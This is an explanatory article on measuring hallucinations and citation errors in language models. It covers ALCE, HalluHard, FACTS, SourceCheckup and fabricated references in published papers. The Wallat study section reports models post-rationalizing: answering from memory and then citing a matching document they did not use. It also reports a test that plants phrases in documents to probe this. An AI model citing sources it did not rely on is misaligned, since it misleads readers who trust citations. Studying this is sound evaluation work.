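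Even a low rate of this error matters when most documents contain the answer. Suppose a company uses a model to search 1,000 contracts for a limit on the supplier's liability, and 40 of the contracts have no limit. The model is right 95% of the time, whether or not a contract has one.

| | Model reports a limit | Model reports no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 960 contracts with a limit | 912 | 48 |
| 40 contracts without a limit | 2 | 38 |

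More than half of the 86 contracts that the model flags as having no limit do have one. The company's lawyers would still save time by reading only those 86, but they would miss the two unflagged contracts that also have no limit.

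## Whether citations are real and support the claim

When a model answers an open question, it usually isn't given a document to rely on. It chooses its own sources and cites them so that the reader can check each claim. A citation can fail in several ways, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

### Four properties of a citation

Suppose a local historian asks a model with a search tool about the Tarn Street bridge. The bridge, the answer and the sources are invented. The model replies in four sentences:

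1. The bridge opened in 1931. (It cites the council's history page, which gives that date.)
2. Engineers closed it in 1978 after finding cracks. (It cites a newspaper article, which reports the closure but gives flood damage as the reason.)
3. The repairs cost £2 million. (It cites a 1982 article in an engineering journal. The journal is real, but it never published such an article.)
4. About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. (It cites nothing.)

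A good citation has four properties, and this answer has a problem with each of them:

- Existence: the source is real and its details are correct. The third sentence fails, which makes it a reference failure.
- Support: the source backs the claim. The second sentence fails because the article gives a different reason for the closure. This is a content-grounding failure.
- Coverage: every claim that needs a source has one. The fourth sentence fails.
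- Reliance: the model used the source to produce the claim. The first sentence might fail, but the historian can't tell from the answer. The model may have learned the date in training, written the sentence from memory, and then attached a page that happened to agree.

Claims are judged against the cited source, so a true claim can fail. For example, the claim that cracks closed a bridge fails if the cited newspaper gives another reason, even if the newspaper is wrong. A claim can also pass and be of little use. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for what the user intends to do. A tourist website might be adequate for the year a bridge opened, but not for the weight it can carry.

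### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that measures support and coverage automatically. The model receives a question and several passages of 100 words, and has to cite passages for what it writes. Each sentence normally counts as one statement. A smaller model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, then reads each statement alongside its cited passages. Two formulas give the scores for a response:

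citation recall = statements fully supported by their cited passages ÷ all statements

citation precision = relevant citations on fully supported statements ÷ all citations

For recall, the checker joins all the passages cited for a statement, so two passages can support it together even if neither does alone. A statement without a citation scores zero. For precision, a citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations together do. A second source that fully supports the claim does not lower the score, because careful writers often cite more than one source for an important point.

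In the answer about the bridge, only the first sentence has full support, so recall is 1 out of 4, or 25%. Precision is 1 out of 3, or 33%. If the model had also cited a leaflet that mentions the bridge but not its opening date, recall would stay the same and precision would fall to 25%.

The two scores don't show whether the answer is any good. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could copy out the first passage it found and cite that passage, which would give almost perfect citation scores. They therefore also measure correctness, which for one set of ambiguous factual questions is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. These are two of the results for ChatGPT on that set:

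| Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads five passages, then answers with citations | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| The model answers from memory, and the system finds a passage for each statement afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The two methods produced almost equally correct answers, but the citations were far worse when the system added them after writing the answer. On a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half the responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not fully supported by their citations. These models are obsolete, but the formulas still clearly distinguish missing support from unnecessary citations. The formulas do not test whether a cited source exists, because the model chooses from real passages.

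### Whether the model relied on the source

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied the fourth property, reliance. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used the document to produce the statement. ("Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in tests of summaries.) They suspected that models sometimes post-rationalize, meaning that they answer from memory and then look for a document that matches the answer.

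In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another describes Berlin's nightlife. A model that can already answer the question without the documents may cite the first one without using it, and the citation looks the same as if it had. It may also cite the second, only because it contains the word "Berlin".

The researchers tested this with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents:

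1. They gave the model real questions that people had asked, with five Wikipedia passages for each, and collected its cited answers.
2. They took a cited phrase from each answer. Most were only a few tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to the end of a different document, without any facts to go with it.
4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

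The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. The results depended on which document the researchers had altered:

| Altered document | Cited for the planted phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase isn't evidence for a claim, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. The 57% measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. The paper's abstract can give the impression that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized, but the experiment didn't measure that, and a phrase at the end of a relevant document may look like a real, if clumsy, part of it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that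 they tested only one model.

They also suggest checking a citation by changing the relevant fact in the cited document. If the date on the council's page were changed to 1933 and the model still answered 1931 while citing that page, its answer would have come from somewhere else.

Readers who find the claim in the cited source have little reason to care how the model arrived at it. Whether the model used the source matters more to readers who don't check, because they take the citation as a sign that it did. It also matters when a document changes, because a model that answers from memory may repeat an outdated drug dose and cite an old page that agrees with it, even if the search also found the new label.

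### How HalluHard scores an answer

In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues require models to cite sources during conversations and test whether those sources exist and support the models' claims. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court should admit a witness's account of what a mechanic said the night before an alleged assault. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries for a particular networking task.

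Each conversation has three turns and starts with an opening question. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model writes a natural follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the first three fields. They drew five claims at random from each answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims per model and field. The rate is then:

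HalluHard hallucination rate = claims with a reference failure or a content-grounding failure ÷ claims checked

Sampling a fixed number of claims stops a model from lowering its error rate by writing less, but it also hides how many errors a reader would see. An answer with 40 claims and a 20% error rate contains eight errors, while one with 10 claims and a 30% error rate contains three.

The judge checks only cited claims. In the answer about the bridge, it would check the first three sentences, and two would fail, for a failure rate of 67%. The uncited traffic figure would not affect this rate, so the rate does not measure what share of the claims have citations.

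Programming answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge looks for packages that do not exist, instructions to install them, and calls to functions that do not exist. One such error marks the whole answer as a hallucination:

HalluHard hallucination rate for code = answers with at least one such error ÷ all answers

The two rates are not comparable, because a longer program has more chances to contain an error.

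### How strict the judge is

The earlier comparison with two postgraduate students also included a general search model from OpenAI. It matched the students slightly more often than HalluHard's judge did on references (98.0% compared with 97.0%) but less often on content (84.9% compared with 87.9%). It also cost about three times as much.

Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the decisions on references and 86% of those on content. Reviewing an existing decision is easier than grading from scratch, so these figures may slightly overstate the agreement. They report no similar check for medical guidelines.

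Most of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645 and the citation gave page 644. It rejected a claim because a book on learning supported the general advice but did not contain the sample questions for teachers that the model had added. The judge was too lenient on a claim about a legal case over the trademark "Fish-Fri", accepting a general rule about puns that the court had never stated.

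The judge's instructions require the source to support every part of a claim, so a claim with one unsupported detail counts as a hallucination even if the rest is right. A lawyer would probably want this standard, since a small addition can change what a case means, but a reader who wants a general introduction to a subject might accept many of the rejected claims.

### What search changed

These are some of the results from February 2026, as percentages. Companies have released newer models since then.

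| Model | Medical guidelines | Research | Law | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
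| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

Without search, the models had to name sources and describe their contents from memory, and most of their claims about research and medical guidelines failed. Questions in these fields tend to require details found only in the full text. The questions are also deliberately difficult, so the rates do not apply to everyday requests.

Search helped Opus 4.5 most on medical guidelines, where its rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2%. It did not help on code, where the rate went from 25.7% to 29.0%, though with 600 answers behind each figure, that rise could be chance. For GPT-5.2, search halved the rate on code but made no clear difference in law. An average over the four fields would hide these differences and would also mix shares of claims with shares of answers.

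Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. The last column is the overall rate minus the reference failures, which leaves claims whose source is real but does not support them.

| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Real source, no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46% |
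| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% |

The first two columns overlap, so adding them would count some failures twice. A claim with an invented source also counts as a content failure under the judge's published instructions for law, because a nonexistent source cannot support anything. The instructions for research are similar.

Search removed most of the invented references for both models. But GPT-5.2 cited a real source that did not support its claim almost as often with search as without it. Its content-grounding failures and reference failures both fell by 22 points. For Opus 4.5, search halved the share of claims in the last column.

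The difference may come from the sources as well as the models. Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from a search result, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers it had seen only in summary. An encyclopedia page that supports the claim would serve a student who wants an overview well, but a researcher who needs the original paper might still prefer GPT-5.2's citations, provided she reads the papers herself.

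Reasoning had mixed effects on error rates. In law, GPT-5.2 without search had an error rate of 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned for longer, so a lower rate did not always mean fewer errors in total.

### Why errors rose in later turns

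In law, research and medical guidelines, the rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' own earlier mistakes. A model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including any false citations it has already given, and may treat them as correct.

In the research conversations, 34 of the 166 incorrect references (20%) that GPT-5.2 gave in its first answers appeared again later. The share was 12.5% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 3.9% for Opus 4.5.

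Repetition is therefore a problem but probably not a full explanation, since at least four-fifths of the incorrect references did not reappear. An early error could also mislead the model without being repeated word for word. Or the later questions may have been harder, because the model that wrote the legal follow-ups had instructions to make them specific, and specific questions require the details that models most often get wrong.

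The programming results suggest that the questions matter. The rates fell in later turns, and Fan and colleagues explain that a conversation might begin with a request for a whole program and end with a request to fix one function, which leaves less room for invention. An experiment could separate the effect of the questions from that of earlier errors by correcting the errors in the first answer and then asking the same follow-up question. Until someone runs it, a cautious user can check the first answer's sources before asking for more, or start a new conversation.

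### The same answer with different denominators

Studies of citations in everyday use count different things, and the choice can change the result several times over. These are four ways to score the answer about the bridge:

| What the study counts | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references, out of all citations | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Failed claims, out of claims with a citation | 2 of 3 | 67% |
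| Unsupported statements, out of all statements | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Answers without full support, out of all answers | 1 of 1 | 100% |

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both of the last two measures. Its system, SourceCheckup, splits a medical answer into statements and uses a judge model to check each one against the sources the answer provides. Stanford HAI, a university institute, reports that the judge agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

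One study tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

Those last two figures also show that the errors were concentrated in some answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's answers were. A patient would therefore often receive a fully supported answer, and sometimes one with several unsupported statements. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

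### Legal research tools and news answers

Legal research tools can still hallucinate when they search a database of real cases before answering, a step that is meant to prevent invented references. Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions, which HalluHard reuses. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025).

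In that study, an answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. A correct answer without a citation counted as incomplete rather than as a hallucination. The range is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable to HalluHard's 33.0% for Opus 4.5 with search, which is a share of claims. The tools date from 2024, and the companies have changed them since, but the study is still good evidence that a model can misdescribe real cases even when it has a database of them.

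In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found significant sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

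The journalists also counted whole answers, so an answer with even one serious fault was included in the 45%. Because the category for sources combines missing and incorrect citations, the 31% covers claims with no citation, citations to sources that don't exist, and citations that don't support the claim. It measures how often a reader would have trouble tracing the news to its origin, but a developer can't use it to decide which kind of failure to fix first.

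### Research agents

A research agent is a system that searches repeatedly, reads many pages and writes a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested whether the web addresses cited by research agents and commercial models exist, and found that 3% to 13% of them were fabricated.

Other tests of agents concentrate on support. The paper summarises two of them:

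- DRBench, from 2025, has 100 research tasks at the level of a doctoral student. It checks whether the page at a cited address supports the claim. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.
- DRACO, from 2026, has 100 tasks based on how people use the search company Perplexity's product. The best system met only 65% of the standard for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, its two weakest areas. Medicine and law had the rubrics with the heaviest penalties.

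The 94% and the 65% do not show that agents became worse within a year, because the tasks and the scoring differ.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* argues that tests of support overestimate reliability because they assume that the cited page can be opened. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and 10 of them cite invented addresses. If a test excludes those 10 and the sources support 85 of the remaining 90, the score will be 94%, although the sources support only 85% of all the claims. The size of this effect depends on how each test treats addresses that do not open, some of which may have led to real pages that disappeared after the agent cited them.

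### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers have started to find invented references in published papers. The largest count so far comes from a research letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they built an automated system to check the references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from a free online archive. The system compared each reference with the official record for its identifying number, then searched four databases for any title that did not match. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the databases, and only as an error if the title was real but the number was wrong.

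The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. As a share of the 97.1 million references it checked, this is about 1 in 24,000. As a share of papers, it is about 1 in 880, and the rate has risen quickly:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The true number of fabricated references could be higher or lower than the published count. The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged may be real. HealthDay reports that the system also left out the 23% of references that had no identifying number in the medical database PubMed. Invented papers are less likely than real ones to have such a number. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. The fabricated references that were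 left out or missed probably outnumber the real ones that were flagged, so the published count is probably too low.

The count does not establish that language models caused the increase. The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, when papers written with the help of the new models would have begun to appear. But companies that sell fraudulent papers may also have become more active, and the archive's coverage of journals changed. The count is also a poor measure of how often models invent references, because authors, reviewers and editors could have removed some before publication.

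Counts from computing conferences show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. That is about 1%, nearly three times the rate in the biomedical papers from early 2026, although the detection methods differ.

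Careful checking can reduce such counts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after checking them by hand. At the only conference with complete data for both years, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 came from seven papers, so a few careless authors could account for much of the increase.

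Researchers disagree about when journals should retract papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former editors of medical journals want every affected paper retracted, because authors are responsible for everything they publish. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had one or two, and he thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool gave them. But in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each with real specialists listed as authors and a plausible date.

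Errors in references long predate language models. Earlier reviews cited by Topaz and colleagues found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Most were presumably mistakes about real papers, such as a wrong year or page, so a reader could still have found the source.

Mohammad Hosseini, a specialist in research integrity, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. HalluHard's results support him, since models with search cited real papers that did not support their claims far more often than they invented papers. An automated system can search databases for 97 million titles, but checking whether a paper supports a claim requires reading the paper.

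## Why one hallucination score can mislead

People choosing a model often want a single number for how much it makes up. The argument against relying on one has three premises:

1. Tests of hallucination measure different abilities.
2. Models rank differently on those tests.
3. An average of the tests does not show which ability is weak.

If all three claims are true, a buyer who looks only at the average may choose a model that is bad at the task they need it for. The FACTS suite is useful for checking these claims because Cheng and colleagues published its four scores as well as their average.

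### The FACTS table

FACTS Parametric tests closed-book recall, and FACTS Grounding tests answers from a supplied document. The other two tests are:

- FACTS Search, which has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without looking things up. One asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before then. All models use the same search tool, so a better search engine cannot explain a higher score.
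- FACTS Multimodal, which has about 1,500 questions about images. A reply is accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts neither the image, common knowledge nor a list of facts that people wrote in advance.

The FACTS Score is the plain average of the four results. Cheng and colleagues recommend analysing the tests separately for the most complete picture, and say they added the average to make comparison easier. They do not base the equal weights on how often people use each ability or how much harm its failures cause.

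These are the results from December 2025, in percentages:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
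| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.1 | 61.8 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 74.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 46.5 | 54.8 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.8 | 56.1 | 28.6 | 20.4 | 66.3 |
| o4-mini | 37.6 | 29.3 | 34.5 | 20.5 | 66.2 |
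| Grok 4 Fast | 36.0 | 43.1 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 67.3 |

### Do the tests measure different abilities?

Some tests give the model a document to read, such as a contract it has never seen and so can't recall, while closed-book tests make it answer from memory.

Changes between successive models are better evidence that the tests measure different abilities. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But its failures on Grounding rose by about a fifth, from 25.8% to 31.0% of replies. If all the tests measured the same ability, a model that improved so much on two should not have got worse on a third.

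The scores also depend on how the researchers built each test. They removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for one group of questions they also removed any that Gemini could answer with ordinary search tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on Grounding but last on Search. It may be poor at searching, but the filter may also have left it with unusually hard questions. The tests measure different abilities, but a low score on one of them does not always mean that the model is weak in that ability.

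### How much do the rankings disagree?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the correlations across the 15 models, calculated from the table above:

| Tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Grounding and Parametric | 0.28 |
| Grounding and Search | 0.04 |
| Grounding and Multimodal | 0.54 |
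| Parametric and Search | 0.23 |
| Parametric and Multimodal | 0.54 |
| Search and Multimodal | −0.10 |

A correlation of 0.28 is low. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and in 43 of them the model that does better on Grounding does worse on Parametric. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen in about 52 pairs.

These correlations are uncertain because 15 models are a small sample and many of them are closely related. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from zero. One or two models can also change the result greatly. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the correlation between Grounding and Search from 0.04 to 0.54. The choice of Search questions may have put some models at a disadvantage, including these two, so the 0.04 correlation is poor evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

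Large differences between particular models are more convincing. OpenAI's o3 scored about 26 points higher than Claude 4.5 Opus on Parametric and about 26 points lower on Grounding. The margins of error are only two to three points, so chance cannot explain the reversal. This supports the second premise for anyone choosing between those two models, even if the tests agree more closely for other models.

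### What the average leaves out

The FACTS Scores of o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus are 52.0 and 51.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who saw only these scores would reasonably conclude that the two models were interchangeable.

The order also depends on the weights. If Grounding counted for 40% and the other tests for 20% each, Opus would lead by 53.4 to 48.8. If Parametric counted for 40% instead, o3 would lead by 53.0 to 47.1.

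The FACTS Score weights its tests equally, but Parametric can affect the ranking much more than Search because its scores vary more. Parametric scores range from 15.8 to 76.4, while Search scores range only from 60.0 to 83.8. The ranking by FACTS Score correlates at 0.92 with the ranking on Parametric, but only at 0.52 with Grounding and 0.37 with Search. It is therefore close to a ranking of closed-book recall, which may matter little to a company whose product looks everything up.

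Results for newer models raise the same problem. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, runs the live leaderboard. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter, these models led it in March 2026:

| Measure | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Score | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.7% |
| Grounding | GPT-5.2 | 76.2% |
| Multimodal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% |
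| Parametric | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.9% |
| Search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher on Parametric and Search than Gemini 3 Pro did in December, but its average was about a point lower. Its Grounding and Multimodal scores must therefore add up to about 106, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro. A user who works with documents or images can't tell from the average which of the two fell. The newsletter is a second-hand source, and companies have released newer models since March.

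Even a single test can combine different faults. On Multimodal, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.1% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%. Gemini covered the essential facts in more of its replies (68.4% against GPT-5's 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions in more of its replies (64.7% against Gemini's 57.3%). One description of a mural covered every essential fact but failed because it said the artist's name was in white when it was in black.

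The third premise is therefore correct, but it is only a reason not to quote the average alone. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* advises companies to use the test that matches their purpose, such as Grounding for a customer support bot and Search for a research assistant. This is good advice, though the separate scores also have problems.

### Judge errors matter most when hallucinations are rare

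A judge model misses some hallucinations and flags some sound answers, and the measured rate combines both errors:

measured rate = true rate × share of hallucinations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of sound answers flagged

Suppose a judge catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged answers that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
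| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 96% |

When a model's true hallucination rate is 2%, almost three-quarters of the answers the judge flags as hallucinations are sound. If the model halved its true rate to 1%, its measured rate would fall by only about an eighth. When the true rate is 60%, the same judge slightly underestimates it, because the hallucinations it misses outnumber the sound answers it wrongly flags. Comparing models that seldom hallucinate therefore requires a much more accurate judge than comparing models that often do.

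Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − share of sound answers flagged) ÷ (share of hallucinations caught − share of sound answers flagged)

This correction recovers the true rate of 2% from the measured 6.7%, but only if evaluators know the judge's false alarm rate precisely. With a false alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.1%, and with 6% it would be 0.8%.

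The judge's false alarm rate may also differ between models. If one model's writing style raises that rate to 7%, a true hallucination rate of 1% becomes a measured rate of 7.8%. The model would then rank below one that hallucinates twice as often.

The FACTS Grounding results show that such differences can matter. In the check against human ratings, the two judges caught an average of 58% of ungrounded replies. At that rate, they would have failed at most 58% of o3's replies, even if every one had been ungrounded, but 64% failed. Some of those replies may have failed because they didn't address the request, or the judges may have caught a larger share of o3's errors than of those in the human-rated sample. In either case, correcting o3's score with the error rates from that sample would give a meaningless result.

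### Answers can change while the average stays the same

A model may have nearly the same accuracy under two versions of a prompt but get different questions right with each. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) named this prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations* and measured it in 16 open-weight models on eight benchmarks.

Researchers changed the order of the answer options in Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical exam questions, but not the wording. One question described a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain who needed treatment for possible Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order. A version of the same model further trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, which is wrong because the drug carries risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy score would count both models' errors the same way.

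The researchers calculated ambiguity, which is the share of questions on which a model's choice changes at least once across the versions of the prompt. These are two of the Med-HALT results:

| Model | Average accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

The accuracy of Llama 2 and Llama 3 each varied by less than half a point between versions of the prompt, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about 60% of the questions, almost twice as many as Llama 3.

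Ambiguity can make a model look less stable than it is, because a single different answer is enough for a question to count as ambiguous. Suppose a model gives the same answer under nine orders and a different one under the tenth. Two orders chosen at random would still give the same answer about 80% of the time. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate this probability, which they call self-consistency, and treat a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 80%.

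Under this less strict measure, answers are classed as consistently correct, consistently wrong or variable. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was about 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers were consistently correct. Some of the accuracy therefore came from answers that a different prompt could have changed.

The distinction between stable and unstable errors matters when choosing a remedy. Asking a model twice and rejecting answers that disagree would catch many unstable errors, but not errors the model repeats every time. Ganesh and colleagues found that four common methods of detecting hallucinations were better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than correct answers from wrong ones. Adding a search step reduced errors overall, but rewording a question could change which documents the search found, and so change the answer.

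Med-HALT shows that an average score can stay steady while individual answers change. But the models in the study are old and the questions were all multiple choice, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often a current chatbot changes its advice. The results also can't be compared directly with those from TruthfulQA, where the researchers reordered the examples in the prompt instead of the answer options.

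### Revised tests and missing details

A model's score can also change because the test has changed. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and declines the other 100. The designers then remove 300 easy questions that every model answered correctly.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Net score | 30 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 75% | 75% |

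Two of the model's scores have fallen sharply, although the model has not changed. The hallucination rate stays the same because its formula leaves out correct answers.

Most models' net scores fell for a similar reason when Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro led the original version with 13 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with 54. Since most models score lower on the new version, the 41-point difference probably understates the improvement.

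New judges can have the same effect even when the questions don't change. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the table above gives 74.2% and 69.9%. The higher figures probably come from the first version of the test, whose judges missed more ungrounded replies. A buyer who compared Flash's 85.3% with Pro's 74.2% would wrongly conclude that Flash was more faithful to documents.

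Reports of a score also often leave out the settings. On HalluHard, for example, web search roughly halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues clearly label the results with and without search, but an article that gave only "the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5" could be using either.

Cheng and colleagues give Claude 4.5 Sonnet a Search score of 74.5% in their combined table, where the model's name includes "Thinking", but 69.8% in their detailed results, where it does not. They do not explain the difference, which may come from the reasoning setting or from a mistake. Using the lower figure would reduce the model's FACTS Score by about 1.2 points.

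### The case for a single score

A single score is convenient, but its weights may not suit a particular user. The FACTS table has 60 results, covering 15 models on four tests, and few people can compare them all at once. An average is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, especially for someone who will use a model for many purposes and doesn't yet know which will matter most.

Some single scores are also very stable. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience version 1.1, so the models rank almost the same on either set.

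Both question sets test closed-book recall, so the correlation between them doesn't show how reliably models handle documents or citations. A correlation of 0.991 also allows small differences. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical discrepancy for an individual model would be almost three points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points, so a different set of questions might reverse their order.

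The best argument for a single score is that a company's larger models tend to be better at everything. HalluHard includes three sizes of GPT-5, three sizes of Claude 4.5 and two of Gemini 3. The larger model had a lower hallucination rate in 19 of the 20 comparisons between each model and the next size up in each of the four fields. The exception was medical guidelines, where GPT-5 had a rate of 92.8% and GPT-5 mini 92.7%.

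The FACTS results are similar. The table includes five pairs in which a company offers a main model and a smaller or faster one:

- GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini
- o3 and o4-mini
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast
- Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet

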